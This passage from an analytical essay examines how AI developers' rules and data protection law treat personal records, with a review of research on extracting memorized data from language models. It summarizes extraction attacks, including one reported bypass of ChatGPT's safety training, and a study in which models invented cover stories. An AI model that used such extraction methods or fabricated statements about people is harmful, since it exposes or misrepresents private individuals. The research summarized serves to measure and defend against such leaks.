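The existence of a record can itself be sensitive. Brown and colleagues point out that if a model was trained on clinical records, learning that someone was in the training data could reveal a disease. Small disclosures also add up, as OpenAI warns about confidential instructions, because someone can guess repeatedly and treat each refusal as a sign of a correct guess. Supplied records have the same problem. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) counts it as a leak if an observer can tell from a routine answer that a saved memory, such as a pregnancy, was in the context, even if the answer never mentions it.

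The two companies differ somewhat on honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to "basically never" lie. Claude may decline without giving a reason, but it should be open about declining. In one of Anthropic's examples, a business builds an assistant called Aria on Claude and wants to keep that private. Claude may avoid confirming or denying that Aria is built on Claude, but it may not directly deny being Claude. Similarly, Claude can decline to confirm or deny Maria's diagnosis, but it should not lie about it.

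OpenAI prefers that a model refuse rather than lie, and that it mislead by omission rather than state a falsehood, but ranks revealing confidential information as worse than either kind of lie. Where a higher rule prevents a straight answer, the model should answer as if it did not know. OpenAI's examples of such rules are those on dangerous and privileged information, not its privacy rule, so it is unclear whether a model could feign ignorance about a stored diagnosis. It should not need to, since refusing in the same way whether or not it knows the diagnosis reveals nothing about the person.

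*Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that seems at first to favour lying. In 792 scenarios, seven models drafted replies for users who wanted to keep something private. The models left the secret out, described it vaguely, replaced it with a plausible cover story, or made no effort to hide it. A simulated recipient then asked two natural follow-up questions, and another model tried to guess the secret. The follow-ups raised the rate of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points for vague replies, 8.3 for omissions and 3.9 for cover stories. The researchers think evasive replies sound suspicious and invite more questions. On a combined score for privacy and usefulness, cover stories averaged 0.764, omissions 0.730, no protection 0.694 and vagueness 0.664.

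Cover stories scored best overall because they made replies more useful, and the score does not penalize false statements. But omissions leaked less than cover stories for all seven models when partial guesses were also counted. The paper did not test open refusal as a strategy. In one of its examples of omission, the model answers a question about a colleague by chatting about office coffee machines, which would probably make the user curious.

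Xiao and colleagues deny that cover stories are deception, provided that they concern only the user's own details and the recipient does not need the truth. People who tell a manager that they have "a personal appointment" when they are seeing a therapist leave out a detail, but what they say is true. In the paper's longest example, a user's partner asks about a named colleague who is in trouble at work, and the drafted reply breaks the proposed limit by blaming a different named man for a made-up incident. For stored records, a cover story would be worse than silence, since one about Maria's illness would be an invented record about a real person. The experiment suggests that a refusal should be plain and complete, so that it leaves nothing to probe.

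### Eight requests

The arguments lead to the same answer for some requests and to conflicting answers for others. The equivalence argument is not in the table because it requires only that the model treat matching flows alike, which favours neither side.

| Request | Arguments for helping | Arguments for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own bank statement | Possession, evidence, accuracy, notice | Other recipients, if an agent sends it on |
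| A relative's test results, pasted to understand them | Possession, evidence | Notice |
| A tenant's medical bill, pasted by a landlord | Possession | Notice, misuse |
| A named private person's diagnosis, with nothing pasted | None | Evidence, accuracy, notice, audience |
| A minister's declared shareholdings | Public record | Accuracy |
| "What do you know about me?" | Notice; possession, for saved memories | Accuracy, audience |
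| Filling gaps in a pasted record from memory | Possession, for the visible part | Accuracy, audience |
| Confirming a rumour | Possession, apparently | Accuracy, audience |

If a user pastes a bank statement and asks for the total spent on food, the model should give it without hesitation, even if the statement also shows payments to a friend or a therapist.

The relative's test results are nearly as easy a case, although the possession argument does not quite cover them. A daughter who pastes in her father's blood test has the numbers but doesn't know what they mean, so an explanation tells her something new about his health. The notice argument favours caution because he may not know that she asked. However, families commonly help each other with medical letters, and a model that insisted on proof of consent would turn away many honest carers to stop a few people who are prying. The answer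 should change if she mentions that he has been hiding the results from her.

The conflict is sharper in the landlord's case. He can read the bill himself, but Maria does not know he is asking, and he has power over her home. The model can repeat what is printed on the bill and help him write a polite letter about late rent, but it should not infer a diagnosis from a billing code or help him use her illness against her.

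If someone asks for a named private person's diagnosis without supplying a record, every argument for treating stored and supplied records differently supports declining, and the model should give the uniform refusal. By the equivalence argument, the model also should not search the web for the leaked bill and share it with the same stranger.

The model should answer the question about the minister's shareholdings. The public is the intended audience for this information, so the audience argument, which usually favours caution, gives no reason to withhold it. The only concern is accuracy. Shareholdings change, and what the model learned in training may be years out of date, so it should check the current register if it can and otherwise say how old its information may be.

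Two arguments for treating stored and supplied records differently conflict when a user asks, "What do you know about me?" The notice argument favours a full answer, because asking may be the only way for people to find out what a model holds about them. The audience argument favours refusing, because anyone can claim to be someone else. The model can partly resolve this by listing what the user has said in the conversation and what is in the account's saved memories, then explaining that its training data may include information about private people but that it does not reveal sensitive details to someone just because they give a name. For the rest, it is better to ask the company, because staff can check who is asking.

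When a user asks a model to fill gaps in a supplied record, the missing part would have to come from the weights, even though the request looks like help with the record. OpenAI's permission to transform sensitive text does not cover inferring what is missing. Even if Maria herself pastes a torn bill, the model may well fill the gap with a plausible but wrong number. But if the visible part shows charges of $5,060 and a payment of $750, the model can calculate the $4,310 balance without any memory of Maria.

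Rumours are the hardest case to handle honestly. Suppose a user writes that he has heard Maria has cancer and asks whether it is true. He seems to have the information already, but he has only a guess, and a yes would confirm it. The model should give the same refusal whether the rumour is true or false, and it can add that the refusal is not evidence either way. Denying false rumours would be kind to Maria, but if the model did that and refused to comment only on true ones, every refusal would be a confirmation. The model also has no reliable way to know that a rumour about a private person is false.

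## What developers' rules and data protection law say

OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to the default of helping with sensitive records that users supply and withholding those that the model learned only in training. But it separates what the user put into the conversation from everything else, so a record that the model finds by web search gets the same treatment as one it learned in training.

### OpenAI's rule and its exception

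The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model to refuse requests for a person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". OpenAI gives this rule the document's highest level of authority, called root, so neither users nor developers who build on the model can switch it off. For public figures, the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

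The examples address over-refusal (declining a request the model should have fulfilled) as much as disclosure. In one, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email. The model should give the office details, and it breaks the rules if it says it cannot share private information even about public figures. When the user explains that they meant the mayor's personal cell phone, the model should decline and offer official channels instead.

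In a second example, someone who wants a business partnership with a company, Acme, asks for a list of everyone who works there, with emails, home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details. A flat refusal is wrong here too, because the model can suggest a better way to approach Acme. In the worst reply, the model plans to collect names from professional networking sites, guess each person's email address, send test messages to see which ones bounce, and look up homes on a public property map. This plan relies mostly on open sources and uses no memorized records, so a rule about training data alone would not prevent it.

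OpenAI makes an exception for restricted content that the user has directly provided, which a model should transform or analyse. The transformations it lists are translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. In its example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with only the names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce the spreadsheet, although it would have to refuse a request for the same phone numbers without the file.

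The stated reason is that the user already has the text. OpenAI adds that moderators and people who label data need this kind of help, and that many simpler tools can reformat or translate text. However, a simple tool such as a spell-checker could not summarize a long medical file.

The exception allows the model to output only material from the user's own input, so the model should not create or infer missing parts. A link or a title does not count as providing the content, so Maria's landlord cannot paste a link to the leaked bill and ask the model to fetch and summarize it. The exception covers information but not actions. Other rules still apply, including one against helping users who reveal that they intend something illicit. If the landlord pastes the bill and says he wants to use the illness to force Maria out illegally, the model should refuse help that it would otherwise have given.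 If his purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intentions, and OpenAI does not want it to ask about his motives to decide whether to refuse.

Read literally, the rule and its exception produce odd results. Suppose Maria's own bill shows a billing code but no diagnosis, and she asks what the code means. The model would have to infer a sensitive fact that is missing from the text, yet refusing to explain a patient's bill to the patient would be absurd. The rule may allow the explanation, because it makes privacy depend partly on the circumstances. If an agent finds the bill in her inbox, a narrow reading of "directly provided" might exclude it, because she connected the account but did not paste the bill. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records for its own doctors faces a similar problem. The doctors ask for private information, the answers come from the weights,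 and the hospital cannot override a root rule.

Under a separate rule in the Model Spec, a model should not reveal privileged information, meaning content intended only for authorized parties, without explicit authorization. The rule is mostly about business secrets, such as a developer's confidential instructions, but a model that serves several people also needs it for personal records, because a record supplied to the model is not automatically cleared for everyone who talks to it. If a clinic's assistant has the bills of forty patients in its context, each patient can authorize it to discuss only their own.

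### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, on subjects such as agents, mental health and teenage users. None of the entries mentions a change to the privacy rule. A larger revision came on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. OpenAI's release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, lists new guidance on context, memory and personalization but no change to the privacy rule.

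Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The company's red lines, which include a commitment to protect people's privacy when they deal with AI, are the same. But the description of what root rules are for now puts more weight on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private personal information, and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz considers that a bad change. It at least makes explicit that OpenAI regards exposing personal records as one of the harms that no customer may authorize.

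The new guidance on context matters more for supplied records. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI now explicitly asks its models for "contextual integrity". Information that fits in a private answer to the user may be out of place in an email, a team chat or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user told the model some time ago that she was pregnant, and a draft to her colleagues must not reveal this. The guidance closes part of a gap in the older text, whose exception for supplied content concerned what the user already has and had little bearing on what a third party might learn.

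A model should also not use or mention something merely because it is in the context. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. It should distinguish what users said from what it inferred about them, and fully and correctly answer questions about how it used the context. It should never claim to have stored or deleted something when it does not know, for example when a person tells it to forget an illness. Cornelißen suggests testing the rules by asking a model why it personalized an answer, and stresses that they describe intended behaviour, which OpenAI's models do not yet fully match.

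Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem, since hardly anyone would defend announcing a pregnancy in a status report. Maria's agent has a harder choice when the landlord asks why the rent is late, because mentioning the hospital bill might help her. The safest course under the new guidance is probably to ask Maria before replying.

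### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic has no equivalent rule. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request might do harm. Other values on the list, such as access to information and people's autonomy, can conflict with these. The constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, on things like biological weapons, but none concerns personal records. Businesses that build on Claude may not use it to violate their own users' privacy or collect their data illegally, but this rule protects the person in the conversation, not a third party like Maria.

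Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. For personal records, the difference is clearest in unusual circumstances. Claude could explain Maria's billing code to her, or answer a doctor using records it learned when a hospital fine-tuned it, without first finding an exception to a rule. The drawback is that an outsider cannot easily predict what Claude will do, or show afterwards that it broke a rule. Anthropic also suggests an exercise similar to the audience argument, in which Claude imagines the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and chooses the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. For a bare request for a named private person's diagnosis, that exercise and OpenAI's rule should lead to the same answer.

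Anthropic's notice on training data comes closer to addressing stored records. It has cited a principle, used to train Claude, of preferring the response that most respects everyone's privacy, reputation and family life. The principle only compares possible answers and has no separate provision for text that a user pasted.

Under the safety policies described in Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, the model should not reveal personal information that can lead to harm, such as social security numbers. This rule covers the model's behaviour, but the report gives it only one line and does not distinguish between information learned in training and information supplied in a conversation. Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models forbids people to collect, disclose or infer private or sensitive information about individuals unless they have the legal right to do so. xAI's policy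 likewise forbids its users to violate a person's privacy. Because these two policies bind the customer, they would make the landlord responsible for what he does with the bill, but they give little indication of how the model should answer him.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also set rules for customers. They warn that these rules do not replace legal requirements or professional duties, and that people who break the rules may lose access. The landlord could therefore receive an answer from the model that complies with OpenAI's rules and still break the law by using it.

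### Who is responsible under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a *controller* determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a *processor* processes data on a controller's behalf. Controllers have most of the duties. They must have a legal basis for processing, inform people about it, and respond when data subjects exercise their rights.

A developer that crawls the web for training data decides what to collect and why, which makes it a controller. It usually relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. The interest must be genuine, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Health data also needs an exception under the article on special categories. One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public, but it does not apply to Maria's bill because someone else leaked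 it. A task force of European regulators that examined ChatGPT said in May 2024 that publicly accessible data has not necessarily been made public by the person it describes.

Courts have not always been that strict. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Those users had posted the material themselves and could object before the training began, so they were in a much better position than Maria.

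For records in a conversation, responsibility depends on the product. A company that offers a chatbot directly to consumers decides how to store and use their chats, so it is a controller for them. When a business sends customer data to a model through a paid interface, the business is normally the controller and the model's provider is its processor. If the provider also uses those records for its own purposes, such as training, it becomes a controller for that use. In the four hospital bill cases, the roles would probably be as follows:

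| Route | Main controller for the model's use of the bill | Position of the person who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Leak in the training data | The developer | The leaker is responsible for the leak |
| (b) Maria pastes the bill | The chatbot company, for its own copy | Maria is using her own data and has no duties |
| (c) Her landlord pastes the bill | The landlord for his purposes; the company too, if he uses a consumer chatbot | The landlord needs a legal basis, and an exception for the diagnosis |
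| (d) Web search finds the leak | The company that runs the search | The website is responsible for publishing |

The GDPR exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, which should cover the daughter who pastes in her father's blood test. The exemption does not cover the landlord, because he is managing a tenancy for money. He can probably justify processing the $4,310 debt if it explains unpaid rent, but he would struggle to find an exception that covers the illness. Contextual integrity also led to different answers for the debt and the illness.

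The task force also considered that a company offering a chatbot to the public should expect users to enter personal data, and that it cannot avoid its duties by stating in its terms that users are responsible for what they enter. This is in tension with OpenAI's instruction that models should assume users have the right to provide their content. The assumption may be a sensible guide for a model during a conversation, but it does not settle the company's legal position.

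### Whether weights contain personal data

European authorities have disagreed about whether a model's weights are themselves personal data. If they are, storing, copying or selling the model counts as processing every personal record it has memorized. If they aren't, the GDPR applies to the training set and the model's answers but not to the weights.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer refer to an identifiable person. It acknowledged that researchers had recovered training text from models, but thought that doing so could take disproportionate effort. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not over the model itself. Unlawful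 training would also not make it unlawful for somebody else to use the model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the member states' data protection authorities, reached a different conclusion in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. The Irish regulator had asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board answered that this needs a case-by-case assessment. The probability that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the probability that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

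The Board's test is more convincing because it depends on what a person can extract from the model. Hamburg's argument about tokens would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores Maria's name as a series of numbers, yet nobody doubts that a file containing her diagnosis is personal data. But the Board's test is hard to apply, because it gives no number for "insignificant" and the answer may differ between a senator and a woman who appears on one page. A model could be anonymous with respect to Maria and still hold personal data about thousands of other people. The Board expects developers to document how they selected data and how well the model resisted attacks, so extraction experiments become legal evidence.

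Under the opinion, if personal data remains in a model's weights, a business deploying someone else's model should carry out an appropriate check of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, and unlawful training does not make that operation unlawful. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that people then enter.

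Later decisions have not settled the matter. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The ruling supports considering who holds the information and what they can do with it. It is little help to a developer whose model will produce a person's record when given only their name.

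Two copyright judgments from November 2025 differed on whether a model contains copies of its training data. The High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs used in training. A week later, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. Neither court was applying privacy law, but the Munich reasoning resembles the Board's test and would apply easily to a memorized hospital bill.

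The same month, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. The proposal would confirm that AI development can rest on legitimate interests, and would add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set or model despite efforts to keep it out. A developer that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent it from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to others. This fallback is close to the default of withholding stored records, because it would let a diagnosis stay in the weights as long as nobody could obtain it.

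### Erasure, correction and false statements

The GDPR gives Maria the right to ask a controller what data it has about her, to have inaccurate data corrected, to object to processing based on legitimate interests, and in some cases to have data erased. The controller normally has a month to respond. It may ask for more information if it reasonably doubts who she is. The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information, so a minister could not use it to remove a declared shareholding.

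These rights apply to a saved memory or a chat log much as they would to any other file. Applying them to a record stored in the model's weights raises the technical question of whether a developer can remove one fact from a trained model at all. Developers can block an answer more easily than they can change the weights. A block meets the purpose of Maria's request if the chatbot is the only way to reach the record. It doesn't protect her if the developer has published the weights, because anyone can run the model without the block.

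Invented records have led to sharp disputes. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained about ChatGPT on behalf of a public figure whose birthday the chatbot kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that filtering answers to prompts containing the person's name would also block all other information about them. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, this time in Norway, about a private individual. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his children and was serving a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

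The right to correction depends on there being an entry to correct. No training document said that the Norwegian had been convicted of murder, so deleting or amending documents would have achieved nothing. His complaint relied on the GDPR's more general principle that personal data must be accurate. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The regulators' task force had already welcomed such warnings as a way to keep people from being misled, but did not think they satisfied the accuracy principle.

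American defamation law can lead to the opposite result. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as an embezzler. The court gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings and to the journalist's disbelief, and it found no proof of the fault that defamation requires. Under the GDPR, a person can demand that a company stop making a false statement about them without first proving that someone believed it.

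### Records that are public but hard to find

OpenAI's refusal to treat online availability as permission has precedents. The best-known European one is *Google Spain*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2014. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices of a property auction to recover a man's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. He asked for the notices to be removed, but the Spanish regulator rejected his complaint against the newspaper because it had published them lawfully.

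The Court treated Google differently, holding that a search engine is itself a controller and that its processing adds to what the original publisher did. A search for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that they could hardly have put together otherwise. A person can therefore require the search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, even when the page is lawful and stays online. They do not have to show that the links have harmed them. The request can fail if their role in public life gives the public a stronger interest in finding the page.

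Like a search engine, a chatbot that answers "What does Maria Keller owe?" starts from a name and gathers scattered information. The precedent fits retrieved records best, because there is still a link to remove. With a record learned in training, the chatbot supplies the fact itself, often without a source, so the asker cannot see that the page is old or about a different person. That seems a reason for more protection than the Court gave. But the Court did not require Google to judge every search in advance. People make requests, and staff weigh each one. A model that decides within a conversation has to weigh the same interests in seconds, without hearing from the data subject.

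Honouring such a request can also conflict with openness. The Model Spec requires a model to tell the user when it leaves something out because of a legal requirement that goes beyond the document's own limits, and to specify the type of information removed. OpenAI intends this to prevent quiet censorship. But a chatbot that said it had removed information about a man's old debts for legal reasons would disclose the debts. The conflict could arise for an old newspaper notice about someone the model treats as a public figure, but it should not arise for Maria's diagnosis, since the ordinary privacy rule already prevents the answer.

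The nearest US precedent is *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A journalist had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for the criminal record of a man whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI compiled such records from arrests and convictions across the country, many of which were on public record locally. The journalist's side argued that the man had no privacy interest in a summary of public events.

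The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a great difference between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary held in one place. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that comes from records being scattered. The Court also reasoned that the Act exists to let citizens see what their government is doing, and that a private citizen's criminal record normally reveals little about that. The same reasoning counts against answering a neighbour who asks a chatbot about a named resident's minor conviction from twenty years ago.

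The American case, however, puts no legal duty on private companies, because it interprets an exemption in a statute that applies to federal agencies. Three months later the same Court held in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* that a newspaper was not liable for printing a rape victim's name, which it had lawfully obtained from a police report. An American developer that withholds an old conviction is therefore mostly following its own policy, whereas in Europe the convicted person may be able to require the developer to withhold it.

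### When a patient pastes in a medical record

In the United States, a medical record's legal protection depends mostly on who holds it. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, to clearinghouses that process billing data, to doctors and hospitals that bill electronically, and to the contractors that handle patient data for them, known as business associates.

HIPAA would not govern the model's answer in any of the four cases. The hospital must protect Maria's bill while it has it, and must generally give her a copy if she asks. Once she pastes that copy into an ordinary consumer chatbot, HIPAA no longer applies to it, because the chatbot company is not acting for the hospital. HIPAA also does not restrain the landlord or the developer whose crawler picked up the leaked bill. The hospital may have had to report the leak to Maria and to the government, but that duty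 does not extend to the bill once it is in a model's weights.

If the hospital's billing office sends the same document to a chatbot, however, the chatbot's provider becomes a business associate, and the hospital and the provider need a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. An employee who pastes the bill into a personal account without such a contract has probably put the hospital in breach. Developers sell separate products for healthcare. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations for developers, and its announcement, as reproduced by Releasebot, refers them to special requirements for handling protected health information.

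Other American laws cover part of what HIPAA leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell people when somebody obtains their records without permission. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than they need to provide the service a consumer asked for. It is less clear how these laws apply to a general chatbot than to an app made for tracking an illness. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Maria's diagnosis is health data whether the hospital, the chatbot company or the landlord has it, though each would need a different justification for using it.

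## How much personal information can be recovered from the weights

The European Data Protection Board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. Researchers estimate that chance through extraction, which means getting a model to output memorized training data. Their results vary with what the training data contained, how often it repeated each item and what the tester typed.

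### What goes into the training data

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They used software to flag likely personal details in a random 0.1 percent of the collection, then checked the flagged items by eye, which mattered because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers. The sample contained credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and information about children's health. They estimate that the full collection holds at least 136,000 images of CVs.

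CommonPool is mainly used to train image models, but its images come from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers of language models also use. Hong and colleagues report that someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, an older collection of the same kind. One of LAION-5B's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because the collection contains only links.

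The best recent count for text is in *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026). The researchers searched 2.61 million web texts for information that requires special care under Japanese law, such as medical history, disability and criminal record. They kept the 1.06 million texts that mentioned a person's name and had two small language models flag likely cases. A larger model then checked the 2,373 texts that both had flagged and judged that 1,216 contained such information, or about one in 2,100 of all the texts searched. Of these, 377 concerned medical history and 316 disability. The true number is probably higher, since a text that either small model missed never reached the larger one. At the same rate, the full corpus of 184 million texts would contain about 86,000 such texts.

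Documents like Maria Keller's hospital bill seem to make up a small part of this. Only 42 texts were labeled as medical treatment and 9 as diagnostic information. Minamoto and colleagues expected few, because medical institutions normally keep such records private. The labels also do not distinguish a footballer's announced injury from a stranger's leaked file.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes scanned documents that show the social security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of employees, job applicants and people who wrote to tobacco companies. The documents became public through lawsuits to which these people were not parties, and others have since copied them widely as training data. Developers of medical models face a similar problem with ordinary web pages. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) acknowledges that the medical pages used to train one such model may contain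 protected health information, which its developers did not remove from the raw text.

Contact details are far more common than any of these. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens, contains 12.6 million email addresses and roughly 280,000 US phone numbers. Several older open models were trained on the Pile, and most extraction experiments use these models because researchers can check the output against the training data.

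### What counts as memorized

Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce a piece of training text exactly. The usual test comes from Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, and *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies their definition to patient records. The model is given the *m* tokens that come directly before a string in the training data, and it always chooses the most likely next token. If it continues with that exact string, the string is *extractable* with *m* tokens of context.

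A second measure counts how many training documents contain the string. In the definition that Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, take from Carlini's group, an extractable string *s* is *k-eidetic memorized* if

$$\left|\{x \in X : s \subseteq x\}\right| \le k$$

where *X* is the set of training documents. A low *k* is more worrying. A phrase from thousands of documents reveals little about anyone, whereas a name and phone number from two documents may expose a private person.

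Suppose one leaked web page in the training data contains the line "Maria Keller, balance due: $4,310". A tester gives the model the page up to the colon. If the model continues with "$4,310", the amount is extractable with that prompt, and it is 1-eidetic memorized because only one training document contains it. If 500 training documents contained it, the same answer would count only as 500-eidetic.

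If the page also lists the charges and the payment above that line, the model could calculate the balance by subtraction, and the test would still count it as memorized. Much of the disagreement about extraction results concerns such successes.

### Early experiments

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 write large amounts of text and then searched it for passages that looked like training data. They found real training data, including a person's name, email address and phone number.

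Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, asked whether an attacker could use a language model to find out about a chosen person. They distinguished *memorization*, where the model continues a passage from its training data, from *association*, where it gives a personal detail when asked about someone by name. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, on 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from the Enron emails. They left out Enron's own addresses because anyone could guess them from an employee's name.

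Given the 200 tokens that preceded each email address in the training data, the largest model completed 8.8 percent of the addresses. When the prompt gave the person's name but not the email provider or company, the best result was 1.24 percent, and three of the four simplest prompts each produced at most one correct address.

The gap arises because training teaches a model which words are likely to follow others. A model can learn to continue a passage about a person without linking the person to the fact in a way that a differently worded question could use. Such a link is more likely for public figures, because many documents state the same facts about them in different words. Huang and colleagues add that an attacker who has the text before an address on a public page can usually read the address there too.

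Nasr and colleagues moved to production models in 2023. According to Al Sahili and colleagues, Nasr's team extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and bypassed ChatGPT's safety training to make it release more. The extracted text included personal information. Safety training had evidently made the memorized text harder to extract without removing it from the weights.

### What makes recall more likely

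Each time a passage appears in training, the model becomes slightly more likely to reproduce its wording. Later training on other text can undo much of the effect of a single appearance, but the effect of fifty appearances accumulates. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Privacy of LLMs* using email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron part of the Pile. They collected 315,000 outputs from seven models and counted how many of the real details appeared at least once.

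| Times in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

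The recovery rate barely changes up to 13 appearances in the training data and then climbs steeply. An address in an email signature appears in every message and every quoted reply, so people who wrote a lot of email are the most exposed.

Larger models also recall more, because they have more weights to store details beyond general patterns. The clearest evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. Given the same prompts, the Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights produced an average of 1, 6, 88 and 263 real Enron addresses per 5,000 attempts. The percentage of the addresses they produced that were real also rose, from 0.3 to 4.1 percent.

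A longer prompt helps recover personal information because it narrows down the possible continuations. The words "call me at" come before many phone numbers, but the 200 tokens before one number may occur nowhere else. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the largest model completed 5.5 percent of email addresses after 50 tokens of preceding text and 8.8 percent after 200. But a longer passage may also contain more hints about the address, such as its owner's name or employer.

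A model can sometimes reproduce a passage that appears only once in its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on 1,000 passages that each occur once in its training set, the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens, the best method reproduced the next 50 exactly in about half the cases. The passages came from a public contest whose organisers had selected ones they knew the model could reproduce, so this rate does not apply to ordinary web text. A passage that occurs only once can also consist largely of standard phrases that appear elsewhere.

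### Three experiments from 2026

Subramani and colleagues measured how often a model completes a personal detail when given the text before it. They ran detection software over the Pile and checked 1,750 of the results by hand, which left 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). They then gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item. The largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 percent of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent.

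The average combines very different rates. The largest model completed nearly 20 percent of email addresses and 14 percent of IP addresses, but only 3 to 5 percent of phone numbers. The researchers also scored partial matches, but these scores are hard to interpret because any two addresses ending in ".com" partly match. They did not check whether the model could have worked out the answer from the preceding text.

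Makhlouf and colleagues tested an attack that requires almost no knowledge of the training data. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, with blank email headers that contained no names or addresses. In 5,000 attempts, it produced an average of 374 distinct real addresses from the Enron emails. Using the opening words of real training emails raised the average only to 413. However, the attacker cannot choose whose addresses the model produces, and 374 is about 0.4 percent of the 86,689 addresses that the researchers could check.

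GPT-J wrote 4,963 address-like strings per run, of which 7.5 percent matched a real address in the Enron data. When prompts asked for contact details in ordinary sentences, GPT-Neo, a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, produced 1,632 addresses, of which 27 (1.7 percent) were verified. Some of the rest may be real addresses from other parts of the Pile, but many are surely invented. A study that counts every address-like string will therefore greatly overstate the leak.

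An attacker without the training data has trouble telling real email addresses from invented ones. Membership inference methods try to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. When Al Sahili and colleagues used these methods to pick the true continuation from a set of candidates, most did about as well as choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. Email addresses are easier to check by other means than diagnoses are, since an attacker can send a message to an address.

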